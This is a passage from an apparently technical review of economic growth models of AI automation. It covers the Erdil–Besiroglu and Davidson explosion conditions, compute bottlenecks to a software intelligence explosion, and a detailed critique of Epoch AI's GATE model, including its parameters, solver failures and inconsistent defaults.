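The timing example holds the growth rates of software efficiency and calculation per dollar fixed. Both depend on research. Ideas usually get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so progress stays steady only if research effort keeps growing. Until now, that has mostly meant hiring more people. Once AI systems do research, cheaper computing and better software also add to the effort. A model with this feedback calculates the rate of progress instead of taking it from past data, and the result can be a slowdown, steady growth or hyperbolic growth.

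### The argument from increasing returns

A country that doubles its labour and capital can also do twice as much research, and every firm can use a new idea at once, so output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. World population growth fits this pattern. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reports that the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 to 400 million, but 40 years to double from 3.2 to 6.4 billion. The acceleration ended when richer families began to have fewer children.

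Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI could restart it, because investors can turn extra output into extra AI workers. Their production function is

Y = A K^β

where K is everything that investment can expand, including AI workers, and β is its weight in output. Let r_A be the returns to research, the percentage by which one percent more research eventually raises productivity, A. Doubling both K and research then multiplies output by 2^(β + r_A), and growth is hyperbolic if β + r_A is above 1.

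For the US economy, Erdil and Besiroglu set r_A to 0.32, using estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Doubling research therefore raises productivity by 25 percent, and β has to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. Growth could still accelerate if people, land and other inputs that investors cannot expand had a combined weight of almost a third.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that such models are very sensitive to β, since growth fades if β is slightly below 1 and accelerates towards infinity if it is slightly above. That is true of models without research, but Erdil and Besiroglu's result holds for any β above 0.68. The essay makes a better case against their r_A value of 0.32. It predicts that r_A will fall towards zero if AI multiplies the number of researchers without a major technological breakthrough. If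 r_A fell to 0.16, β would have to exceed 0.84 for the result to hold.

Another objection is that the argument leaves out fixed inputs such as land and energy. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as the world uses, and that only 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up. They estimate that output could grow about a hundredfold even if nobody used either more efficiently. Growth of 30 percent a year would reach that level in less than 18 years, so these limits allow a period of explosive growth, but not a long one. The reply is weaker if land and energy are hard to replace, because their weight in output would then rise as they became scarce, and β could fall below 0.68 well before the economy ran out of either.

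Growth could also be explosive without any new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output would grow by more than 30 percent a year if the computing for one AI worker cost less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They estimate the cost at $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a rough guess at how much calculation a human brain performs, so s has to be at least 20 percent. If the brain performs ten times as much, s would have to be 100 percent. Cheaper computing would eventually make up for that, since calculation per dollar rises tenfold in about seven years at 37 percent a year. The formula ignores depreciation, however, and with depreciation of 30 percent a year the required investment roughly doubles.

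### The explosion condition

Erdil and Besiroglu treat technology as a single stock of ideas. Davidson and colleagues separate AI software, computer hardware and all other technology, because research pays off at very different rates in each. In their model, growth is hyperbolic if

f_Y + r_S f_S + r_H f_H + r_A f_A/(1 − α) > 1

Each f is the share of work that AI does: f_Y in producing goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in other research. Each r is the return to research in that field, and α is capital's weight in output.

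The condition comes from following a one percent rise in effective compute around the economy:

- Software research effort rises by f_S percent, which eventually improves software by r_S f_S percent.
- Hardware research effort rises by f_H percent, which improves hardware by r_H f_H percent.
- Other research raises total factor productivity by r_A f_A percent, and output by 1/(1 − α) times as much once capital has caught up.
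- AI labour in production raises output by f_Y percent, again after capital has caught up.

A given percentage rise in output pays for the same percentage rise in chips. The left side of the condition is therefore the further percentage rise in effective compute caused by an initial 1% rise. If it is above one, each increase is larger than the last.

Davidson and colleagues use returns of 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for other research, with a labour share (1 − α) of 0.6. If AI does the same share of work everywhere, that share must exceed 1/(1 + 1 + 5 + 0.53), or about 13 percent, where 0.53 is 0.32/0.6. The table changes one return at a time.

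| Change to the returns | Automation needed in every field | Automation needed in software research alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 100% |
| Hardware 2.5 instead of 5 | 20% | 100% |
| Hardware 1 instead of 5 | 28% | 100% |
| Hardware 0 (no further progress) | 39% | 100% |
| Software 1.8 instead of 1 | 12% | 56% |
| Software 0.5 instead of 1 | 14% | Impossible |
| Other research 0.16 instead of 0.32 | 14% | 100% |

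Hardware accounts for two thirds of the sum, so its return matters most when automation spreads evenly. The return to software research barely affects that threshold, but it determines whether software research could cause an explosion on its own.

The hardware figure deserves the most scrutiny. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also start from a return of about 5, but this is based on all company spending on hardware research, including equipment. They assume human thinking makes up 60 percent of those inputs, which lowers the return to 3. They then double it, because better chips also allow more capable AI, and reduce it to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first. Values from 3 to 6 put the threshold between 12 and 18 percent. If hardware reaches a physical limit, the bottom of that range no longer applies and the threshold rises to 39 percent.

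Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill list software returns of 0.8 in computer chess, 1.1 in linear programming (a method for planning problems), 1.4 in image recognition and 3.5 in programs that solve logic problems. Tadepalli cites an estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. At 1.89, AI would have to do 53 percent of software research to cause an explosion in software alone, while at 0.8 even full automation would not be enough.

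A little automation in other fields makes up for low returns in software. If AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in every other field, those other fields contribute 0.33 to the sum, so a software return of 0.67 is enough to bring the sum to 1. By contrast, automating only the research outside software and hardware contributes at most 0.53. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that automating research might not transform growth without automating production as well.

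Erdil and Besiroglu's condition is a special case of this one. If software and hardware stop improving and AI does all other research, the condition requires AI to do more than 47 percent of the work in production. At that share, with α = 0.4, machines and AI have a combined weight of 0.4 + 0.47 × 0.6 = 0.68, the same threshold as before. When software and hardware also improve, the required share falls from 47 to 13 percent.

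### From a threshold to a date

An economy can pass the threshold decades before growth becomes explosive. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research with 5 percent automation elsewhere leads to infinite output (a singularity) in about six years. With uniform automation, the singularity arrives in about 16 years at 15 percent and about nine years at 20 percent.

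Full software automation with 5 percent automation elsewhere leads to an explosion sooner than uniform automation of 20 percent, even though its feedback is weaker (the left side of the explosion condition is 1.33, compared with 1.51). This is probably because software starts out improving much faster than other technologies, so each round of feedback that runs mainly through software takes less time.

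The dates therefore depend on the starting growth rates, which aren't part of the explosion condition. They also depend on investment rates of 41 and 25 percent of output, which Davidson and colleagues call unrealistic. The whole US economy invests a little over a fifth of its output. If technology and capital both accumulated half as fast, the model would take twelve years instead of six to go through the same steps, but the 13 percent threshold would stay the same.

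A simpler calculation shows how the returns to software research affect the timing example. Suppose software efficiency is growing by 110 percent a year. Then either research effort stops growing, or AI takes over all software research on a fixed number of chips, which makes effort grow in proportion to software efficiency. The last two columns cover the second case. Spending and hardware efficiency grow as before.

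| Returns to software research | Software gain in 5 years, constant effort | Software gain in 5 years, AI research | Wait for a thousandfold rise in AI labour | Time until software efficiency is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.0-fold | 14-fold | 7.1 years | Never |
| 1 | 4.7-fold | 41-fold | 5.6 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 5.4-fold | 320-fold | 4.4 years | 8.1 years |
| 1.8 | 7.5-fold | Infinite | 2.8 years | 3.0 years |

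With returns of exactly 1, automated research only keeps software improving at 110 percent a year, the rate used in the timing example. Using a fixed rate from past data implicitly assumes that research effort will keep growing as it did. If effort stopped growing and AI did none of the research, the wait would be 9.7 years instead of 5.6. A modeller who keeps the 110 percent rate and adds further improvement from automated research may therefore count some of the effort twice.

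The wait changes fairly smoothly as returns pass 1, although the long-run outcome changes completely. Returns of 1.05 imply a singularity, but only after 28 years. These dates also assume that researchers never duplicate each other's work. If doubling the number of researchers raised yearly progress by only 41 percent, the singularity would take twice as long to arrive at the same returns.

Software would probably hit a limit before reaching a singularity. With returns of 1.2, the calculated singularity comes after 8.1 years, but software would reach 10,000 times its initial efficiency, the lower of *GATE*'s two default caps, after 6.3 years.

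Equations in continuous time also assume that every improvement feeds back immediately, whereas training an AI system or designing a chip can take months or years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) models the feedback in separate rounds. He proves that a singularity is possible only if the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero, however large the gain in each round.

One of his examples comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI researchers would run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, computing speed is only 32 times its starting value after four years, and it then rises 16-fold each year. Growth would still be extremely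 fast, but there would be no singularity. Adding a minimum doubling time is therefore a useful test of a growth projection's structure, particularly for hardware, because new factories take about two years to start production.

### When research still needs people

The explosion condition assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. If the elasticity is lower, AI's tasks make up a smaller share of the value of all work as AI labour becomes plentiful, just as they do in ordinary production. Suppose AI does 20 percent of the work in every field and the elasticity is 0.5. After a tenfold rise in AI labour, its tasks account for 2.4 percent of the value of all work, and the left side of the condition falls from 1.51 to 0.18. The feedback therefore weakens unless AI keeps taking over new tasks.

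Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent hyperbolic growth if automation spreads fast enough. Tadepalli's model of an AI laboratory gives an idea of how fast that is. If only people can do a share u of research tasks, then unlimited AI labour can multiply the laboratory's research output by at most

u^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Halving u raises this ceiling 5.9-fold if σ is 0.61, fourfold if it is 0.5 and 2.7-fold if it is 0.3.

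With a fixed number of chips, an explosion requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double both the ceiling and software efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers the chips can run. Otherwise the laboratory runs short of people or of AI researchers.

Tadepalli estimates the return for software efficiency by dividing its log growth rate, 0.92, by the log growth rate of staff at leading AI laboratories, 0.86. The result, 1.07, is barely above the threshold and depends heavily on the software rate. Using the 2.1-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues found would lower the return to 0.86, while using the 6.3-fold gain in one recent estimate would raise it to 2.1. These ratios are rough because the software and staff figures cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues' figure covers 2012 to 2023, but the staff figure mostly covers the years since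 late 2022.

For the ceiling, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he infers that each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that still needed people. He attributes 46 percent of the trend to better software and the rest to more computing.

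Software progress alone would then shrink the human share of research tasks by 69 percent a year, and the explosion requires only 28 percent. In terms of returns, this gives 3.45. Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines have taken over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks in private business each year. AI research may well be much easier to automate than nursing or construction, but the size of the gap shows how much the result depends on METR's tasks being typical of research.

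The return for the ceiling falls to 1.9 with an elasticity of 0.3. If longer tasks also make up more of the remaining work, at the edge of Tadepalli's range, the return falls to 0.77 and people become the bottleneck. When he draws all the inputs at random, both requirements hold in 49 percent of draws, and software efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent. He warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development.

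### Computing for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing that researchers need to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this need one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and no more chips than before might produce ideas much faster than it could test them.

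How serious this is depends on whether careful thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what a software explosion requires after AI becomes able to replace human researchers completely:

| Elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers | Requirement for a software explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Returns to software research above 1 |
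| Exactly 1 | Returns multiplied by researchers' weight above 1 |
| Below 1 | Progress speeds up even with constant research effort |

If computing and researchers have equal weights and the elasticity is one, an explosion requires returns above 2. If the elasticity is below one, Whitfill and Wu consider an explosion fairly implausible, because it would require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances.

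Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make the two good substitutes. But as AI models grow, a realistic experiment also needs more computing. When they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of total computing, the estimate was −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

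The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, so the second estimate is particularly weak.

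Small experiments could ease the bottleneck. If a test on a model a thousandth of the size predicts what will happen at full size, the same chips allow a thousand tests instead of one. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson identifies a central dispute over whether the most important improvements show up in small models. Gundlach and colleagues find that some methods save more computing as training runs get larger, which suggests that researchers could miss them in small tests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that this may make an explosion less likely, but calls the evidence shaky and suggests plausible ways for automated researchers to get around the problem. Whitfill and Wu show that the ability to learn from small tests would affect whether an explosion occurs only if that ability kept improving.

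Software progress could speed up greatly even if limited computing power holds it back. In an example from Forethought's research note, unlimited AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips speed up software progress about 30-fold, so a decade of progress would take four months. The example sets the substitution parameter ρ at −0.2, equivalent to an elasticity of 0.83. The result is very sensitive to ρ. If computing and researchers have equal weights, the maximum speed-up is 32-fold at ρ = −0.2 but only twofold at ρ = −1.

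The number of chips can also grow. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, better hardware and higher output both expand the computing available for experiments. Suppose that AI does all software research, that the return is 1, and that computing and researchers have equal weights with an elasticity of one. Recalculating the feedback under these assumptions lowers software's contribution to the explosion condition from 1 to 0.67. Automation in the other fields then has to exceed 5.1 percent for an explosion, just above the 5 percent in the simulation with a singularity in six years. A moderate need for experiments would therefore prevent that singularity, but slightly more automation in the other fields would bring it back, probably at a later date.

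Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, blame the disagreement among experts mainly on a lack of strong evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes a more direct approach and measures how much each improvement in AI helps with AI research. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point gain on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a figure of about 9 percent since the arrival of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. The feedback was therefore probably too weak to sustain acceleration as of September 2026, although the paper finds it has been getting stronger.

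Faster AI research may also have less effect on GDP than these models imply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow abilities, such as finding more efficient training methods, from the broad abilities that customers pay for. AI could improve rapidly at the narrow abilities without improving much at the broad ones. The explosion condition excludes this possibility because it assumes that a gain in software efficiency raises AI labour by the same percentage in research and in ordinary production. Replacing that assumption with a separate, slower rate of software improvement for production would delay the effect on output, even if AI research itself accelerated sharply.

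## Running a complete model: GATE

*GATE* combines most of the assumptions discussed so far in one model of the world economy, starting in 2025. Epoch AI has put the model online, where anyone can change the settings and rerun it, so it is well suited to sensitivity analysis.

### Three modules and a planner

The first module turns money into effective compute. Spending on chips adds to the stock of computing, and spending on research improves hardware and software, though progress slows as each nears its ceiling. The second module divides effective compute between training AI systems and running them, which determines how many tasks AI can do and how many digital workers do them. The third module combines people, digital workers and other capital in a Cobb–Douglas function, which can also include a fixed input such as land.

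An imaginary planner makes every decision in GATE to maximise the well-being that households get from consumption, with later years counting for less. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides computing between training and running AI. Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper, points out that complete and competitive markets would reach the same result, except that firms ignore the benefits their research brings to others. By default, the planner knows the future, including that AI will eventually be able to do every task.

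No formula gives the best plan, so a program searches for it by gradient descent. The plan has five choices a year for 160 years, or 800 numbers. The program starts from a guess, repeatedly adjusts all the numbers in the direction that raises the planner's total, and stops when further steps barely raise it. The results cover only the first 80 years, since a planner has little reason to invest just before the plan ends.

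### The main parameters

In Epoch AI's experience, the results depend most on the computing needed for full automation, the FLOP gap (explained below), and the returns to hardware and software research. The table gives the paper's defaults and allowed ranges, except for the returns to research, which are covered later.

| Parameter | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute to train AI that can do every task | 10^36.5 | 10^33 to 10^41 |
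| FLOP gap | 55% | 40% to 80% |
| Share of tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Substitution parameter, ρ | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |
| Capital's weight, α | 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Weight of fixed inputs | 0 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Adjustment time for computing | 2 years | 1 to 4 years |
| Steepness of adjustment costs for computing | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Adjustment time for other capital | 1 year | 0.5 to 2 years |

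The adjustment costs for computing are very high. At the default settings, expanding the world's computing by half within a year costs 3.75 times the list price. Doubling it costs ten times the list price, before allowing for chips that wear out.

### The FLOP gap

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation. The FLOP gap measures how much more computing it takes to train AI to do the hardest task than the easiest task it cannot yet do. In *GATE*, the largest training run starts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and full automation needs 10^36.5 FLOP, which is 10.8 tenfold increases away. A FLOP gap of 55 percent means automation spreads over the last 5.9 of those increases. Each one adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do.

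With GATE's default settings, letting AI systems compute for longer when they run has the same effect as making the training run about 316 times as large. The next table accounts for this and shows how much larger the largest training run has to be than the starting run, in effective compute.

| Setting | Before automation spreads | Before AI can do 30% of tasks | Before AI can do every task |
|---|---|---|---|
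| Defaults | 230 times | 4,800 times | 200 million times |
| FLOP gap 40% | 9,600 times | 87,000 times | 200 million times |
| FLOP gap 80% | Already spreading | 38 times | 200 million times |
| Full automation at 10^33 | 6 times | 48 times | 63,000 times |
| Full automation at 10^41 | 24,000 times | 1.8 million times | 6 trillion times |

A larger gap makes automation start earlier and spread more slowly, without changing the amount of training needed to finish. Benzell and Fradkin (2025), two economists who tried the model for their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, cut the gap from 55 to 40 percent. This delayed the surge in growth only from 2027 to 2028, even though the smaller gap means the training run must be about 40 times as large before automation spreads. *GATE* works in one-year steps, so it cannot show a shorter delay. Benzell and Fradkin still found it suspicious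 that the timing depended on a number nobody knows.

The evidence for the default is thin. *GATE* derives it from forecasts that AI could do a substantial part of human work within a decade and from ten years of growth in training computing at past rates. The default run reaches that stage in two or three years, probably because the planner invests far more than companies do and because longer calculation replaces some of the training.

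### Default results

In the default run, Potlogea and Ho report that world output grows more than 20 percent a year by the time AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and more than 30 percent a year once it can do roughly 50 to 70 percent. Growth is already 23 percent in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3 percent. Potlogea and Ho consider the 2027 figure far too aggressive to be plausible, and Benzell and Fradkin put its probability at around one in a thousand.

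These percentages count the tasks AI can do, whether or not it does them. A task that AI can barely do, and only by calculating for longer, may need 100,000 times as much computing per digital worker as it will after enough further training. *GATE*'s automation shares are therefore not directly comparable with surveys of how much work AI does today.

Even with the most pessimistic settings that Benzell and Fradkin could enter, GATE projected growth of about 10 percent in 2030. Varying the settings within their allowed ranges therefore can't show what happens if AI disappoints. To test that case, a user has to cap the share of tasks that AI can ever do, which one of the model's add-ons allows.

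### The rerun with three add-ons

Potlogea and Ho then switched on three optional parts of the model that should restrain growth:

- A "research wedge" of 10 makes the planner count only a tenth of each dollar spent on hardware or software research, because firms keep only part of the benefit.
- Investor uncertainty gives the planner a 50 percent belief that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks, and a 50 percent belief that it will eventually do all of them.
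- Workers who lose their tasks to AI never move to other tasks.

With all three, when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, growth is 12 percent a year, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the last century. Growth still becomes explosive near full automation.

The rerun is less pessimistic than it sounds, because in *GATE* the highest level of automation that investors consider possible is always the true one. Their fear of a limit at 30 percent is therefore always wrong. The add-on tests what happens if investors are cautious about a technology that succeeds, not what happens if the technology stalls.

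The research wedge also has little effect, because *GATE* assumes steeply diminishing returns to research spending in any one year. With the usual exponent of 0.14, counting only a tenth of the spending lowers the expected rate of progress by 28 percent (10^−0.14 = 0.72). The published equation for the wedge seems to leave out a division by the wedge. As written, it would make extra research look about seven times as rewarding, the opposite of what the text describes.

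### What the conclusion about bottlenecks depends on

Potlogea and Ho conclude that bottlenecks from unautomated tasks restrain growth less than sceptics believe. They add that even when bottlenecks are much stricter than the default, growth typically still accelerates greatly within the first five years of a run.

A hand calculation helps show why, and when the conclusion might fail. It assumes that AI supplies unlimited labour for 30 percent of tasks while other capital stays fixed. The table gives the rise in output and, in brackets, the yearly growth if that rise takes three years.

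| Elasticity between tasks | Displaced workers move at once | Displaced workers stay idle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 (default, ρ = −0.65) | 80% (22% a year) | 43% (13% a year) |
| 0.30 (ρ = −2.33) | 39% (12% a year) | 10% (3% a year) |
| 0.17 (lowest allowed, ρ = −5) | 32% (10% a year) | 5% (2% a year) |

If the workers replaced by AI move to other tasks at once, growth stays near 10 percent even at the lowest elasticity, because they all go to work on the bottleneck. If they stay idle, a low elasticity nearly eliminates the boom at this stage. The rerun with idle workers kept the default elasticity, so the published results don't include idle workers with a low elasticity, the combination that would restrain growth most.

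The default elasticity is also high for this purpose. *GATE* bases it on estimates, ranging from 0.45 to 0.87, of how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy. The elasticity between tasks should be lower, and Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3.

The finding that growth becomes explosive near full automation is more robust, but it is weaker evidence about bottlenecks because the elasticity no longer matters once AI can do every task. The result then depends on whether full automation is possible and how fast computing can grow.

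### The investment puzzle

*GATE* starts in 2025, so a user can compare its first year with companies' actual spending. The model put AI investment that year at $25 trillion. The four largest builders of data centres planned to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, about 3 percent of that amount. When Epoch AI launched *GATE* in March 2025, it described an earlier default run that put nearly $20 trillion a year into AI from the start, and called this unrealistic.

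The planner invests so much because full automation would be very valuable. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would shift much of that to AI, so reaching it even a year sooner could be worth tens of trillions of dollars.

But most of the $25 trillion may not buy any chips. *GATE*'s starting stock of computing, 10^28 calculations a year, is worth only $10 billion at the model's own chip price. Under the published adjustment-cost equation, spending $10 trillion on computing in one year would add only $42 billion worth of chips at that price, and the rest would go to the cost of expanding so fast. *GATE* cites one estimate of the world's computing that is 30 times higher than its starting stock, but even starting from there, $10 trillion would buy only about $460 billion worth of chips. The $25 trillion is better understood as what the planner would pay to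 avoid waiting than as a forecast of demand for chips.

Potlogea and Ho looked for reasons real investors spend so much less than the model projects. The research wedge barely changes investment in 2025, which makes sense given how little it lowers expected progress. Adding investor uncertainty cuts initial investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, which is still more than $15 trillion. They also suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, may doubt that AI can do physical work cheaply, or may follow one another and assume that the future will resemble the past. They add that investors may see something wrong with the model.

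They treat the gap as at least some evidence that the world underinvests in AI, although they add that harm from AI would count against investing more. The gap seems to be stronger evidence against *GATE*. Investors make mistakes, but for the model to be right, they would have to be off by a factor of 20 or more, even after the two add-ons. Wachter and Wachter started from what companies actually spend and inferred a GDP gain of only about 5 percent by 2030.

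People may also not save the way the planner does. Benzell and Fradkin argue that people who expect to be much richer might save less, and that *GATE* may underestimate this. They also note that competing laboratories duplicate each other's training runs, whereas a planner pays for each run once. With about five leading laboratories, this duplication would cut useful training computing to a fifth, though they suggest that the resulting delay might be only a year.

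*GATE* does not calculate wages, prices or interest rates, so nobody can compare those with market data.

### Mistaking solver error for sensitivity

Gradient descent can stop at a plan that is better than all similar plans but much worse than the best one. If a user changes a parameter and only one of the two runs fails this way, they can mistake the difference in results for an effect of the parameter.

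The simplest check, which Epoch AI recommends, is to change a setting slightly and rerun the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that growth in 2030 is 25 percent with ρ at −0.65 and 12 percent with ρ at −1. The user can rerun the model with ρ at −0.99 and −1.01. If both runs give about 12 percent, the difference is probably real. If they give about 20 percent, the run at −1 probably failed. Small jumps can also be real, because *GATE* sorts tasks into 20 groups when it assigns digital workers and moves forward a year at a time, so a user should run several values on each side before drawing a conclusion.

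Another check uses the planner's total well-being, which the solver also calculates. Lowering the computing needed for full automation gives the planner more options and takes none away, so total well-being under the best plan cannot fall. If the calculated total falls, at least one of the two runs has failed.

*GATE* has two automatic checks. One solves a simpler version of the problem with fewer choices, and if the simple plan does better, the main search has gone wrong. The other changes how the model values very high consumption, because the search can stall when extra consumption adds almost nothing to well-being. These checks will not catch every failure. The paper warns that extreme values of ρ, of the FLOP gap and of risk aversion (how quickly extra consumption loses its value) can disrupt the solver. Its appendix still contains an editing note to explain how the solver avoids getting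 stuck. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed the model, found that one of his simulations never finished.

### Defaults that disagree

The paper's parameter tables and its text give different defaults for several inputs, besides the cap on software efficiency:

| Input | Table | Text |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP gap | 55% | 52% |
| Exponent on software research spending | 0.0625 | 0.14 |
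| Software research spending at the start | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| World output at the start | $110 trillion | $105 trillion |
| Risk aversion | 1.45 | 1.5 |

Lowering the FLOP gap from 55 to 52 percent roughly doubles how much the training run has to grow before automation spreads, from 230-fold to about 480-fold. The exponent of 0.0625 is probably a misprint, because it lies outside the table's range of 0.14 to 1.

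Epoch AI's online documentation matches the table except in the second row, where it uses 0.14. But it differs from the paper on the returns to research, which it lists among the most important parameters. The documentation gives returns of 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, while the exponents in the paper's text imply 1.8 and 0.44. Doubling research spending would eventually make software 2.4 times as efficient with the documentation's figure, but only 1.4 times with the paper's. Published *GATE* results should therefore list every setting, because "the defaults" could mean either version.

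### Criticism from both sides

Many critics think *GATE* overestimates growth. It ignores the need for robots, the time businesses take to adopt new technology, and the possibility that a few AI companies would restrict supply to keep prices high. Benzell and Fradkin object that the link between computing and automation has an arbitrary shape, and that the model uses a single elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, even trimming hedges and driving a bus. They would also make land and other fixed inputs harder to replace in the model, so that these inputs limit growth more as everything else expands.

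The speed at which chips exchange data may also limit the size of training runs. *GATE* cites work that finds severe limits beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 calculations. At the default settings, full automation needs a training run of 10^34 in effective compute. Software can contribute a factor of at most 10^4, so the run needs at least 10^30 actual calculations, well inside the range where those limits apply.

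Other critics think the model is too cautious, partly because total factor productivity never grows in it. Greenblatt argues that *GATE* in effect ignores AI systems that are faster or better than people, including their effect on AI research. The model's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than his median expectation. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that in *GATE*, software can improve by several orders of magnitude within a year only if the whole economy grows by more than 1,000 percent a year. The model therefore excludes rapid software improvement before most of the economy has changed. It is also unreliable after full automation, when the planner stops training new systems because no human tasks are left to learn.

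Golub's main concern is that *GATE* keeps ρ, which determines how easily people and machines substitute for each other, constant. AI that begins by helping experienced workers may later supervise or replace them, which would change ρ. This could affect the results in either direction, and he thinks many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold. He also asks what would happen if AI created new tasks for people, which the model leaves out.

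Potlogea and Ho see the criticism from both sides as one reason to take the results seriously, though they reject near-certainty either way about explosive growth. The errors affect different periods, so they do not simply cancel out. Leaving out robots makes the early boom arrive too soon, and leaving out productivity growth matters most later, once AI does much of the world's research.

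## Varying the assumptions together and ranking them

Suppose AI can do 30 percent of tasks and people keep doing the rest as before. Cheaper computing then raises AI labour on its tasks a thousandfold, and later a millionfold. The table shows the labour composite, which combines the work of people and AI, as a multiple of its starting level.

| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | AI labour × 1,000 | AI labour × 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
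|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4280 | 1.4286 | 1.4286 |
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 11 | 25 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 63 | None |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the second thousandfold rise in AI labour adds 0.04 percent to the total, but at an elasticity of one it multiplies the total by eight. A modeller who varied computing costs while holding the elasticity fixed would therefore conclude, with no error in the calculation, either that those costs hardly matter or that they matter enormously, depending on which of the two values was used.

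Before varying many inputs at once, a modeller has to decide which values can occur together.

### Why inputs should not be drawn independently

Drawing every input independently leaves out the links between them. Cheaper computing makes more tasks worth handing to AI, gives investors more for each dollar, and lets researchers run more experiments. So if computing gets cheap quickly, use, investment and software progress will probably be high too.

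The three inputs that Korinek and colleagues multiply together (reach, use and the gain per task) show how much this can matter. Suppose that the values in their modest and extreme scenarios are the 5th and 95th percentiles of each input, and that each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The short calculation then gives these productivity gains for 2030:

| Correlation between the inputs | 5th to 95th percentile of the gain | Chance of at least the extreme scenario's gain |
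|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% to 7.7% | 1 in 440 |
| 0.5 | 0.9% to 10.9% | 1 in 45 |
| 1 | 0.7% to 14.4% | 1 in 20 |

The median is about 3.2 percent in every row, but the estimated probability of the extreme result is one-tenth as high with independent draws as with a correlation of 0.5.

Ignoring a link between two assumptions can also make a range too wide. Heavy investment can push up chip prices, as it pushed up rents in 2026. Suppose spending on computing grows by either 20 or 67 percent a year, and calculation per dollar by either 10 or 49 percent. If the two are drawn independently, all four combinations are possible, and the amount of calculation bought each year rises between 4-fold and 95-fold over five years. If fast spending growth always causes a shortage that holds growth in calculation per dollar to 10 percent, and slow spending growth never does, only two combinations remain and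 the range shrinks to between 18-fold and 21-fold. This example is extreme, since spending and calculation per dollar both grew fast between 2023 and 2025. But it shows that a modeller cannot correct for independent draws simply by widening the final range.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, correlated some of the assumptions in his simulations. He assumed a strong correlation between the growth of different kinds of AI investment, and a medium one between how much computing full automation needs and how gradually automation spreads. He later thought he had probably set the correlations too high, which would exaggerate the extreme outcomes.

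Davidson also threw out draws that contradicted the present, such as those in which AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy, and replaced them with new ones. This changed the typical case as well as the extremes. In his best-guess run, AI needs 10,000 times as much effective training compute to do all cognitive tasks as to do 20 percent of them. After the redraws, the median requirement was about 2,000 times as much.

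Where possible, it is better to model the link between two assumptions than to guess their correlation. For example, a modeller can sample a price of computing and calculate from it how many tasks are worth automating.

### RAND's growth simulations

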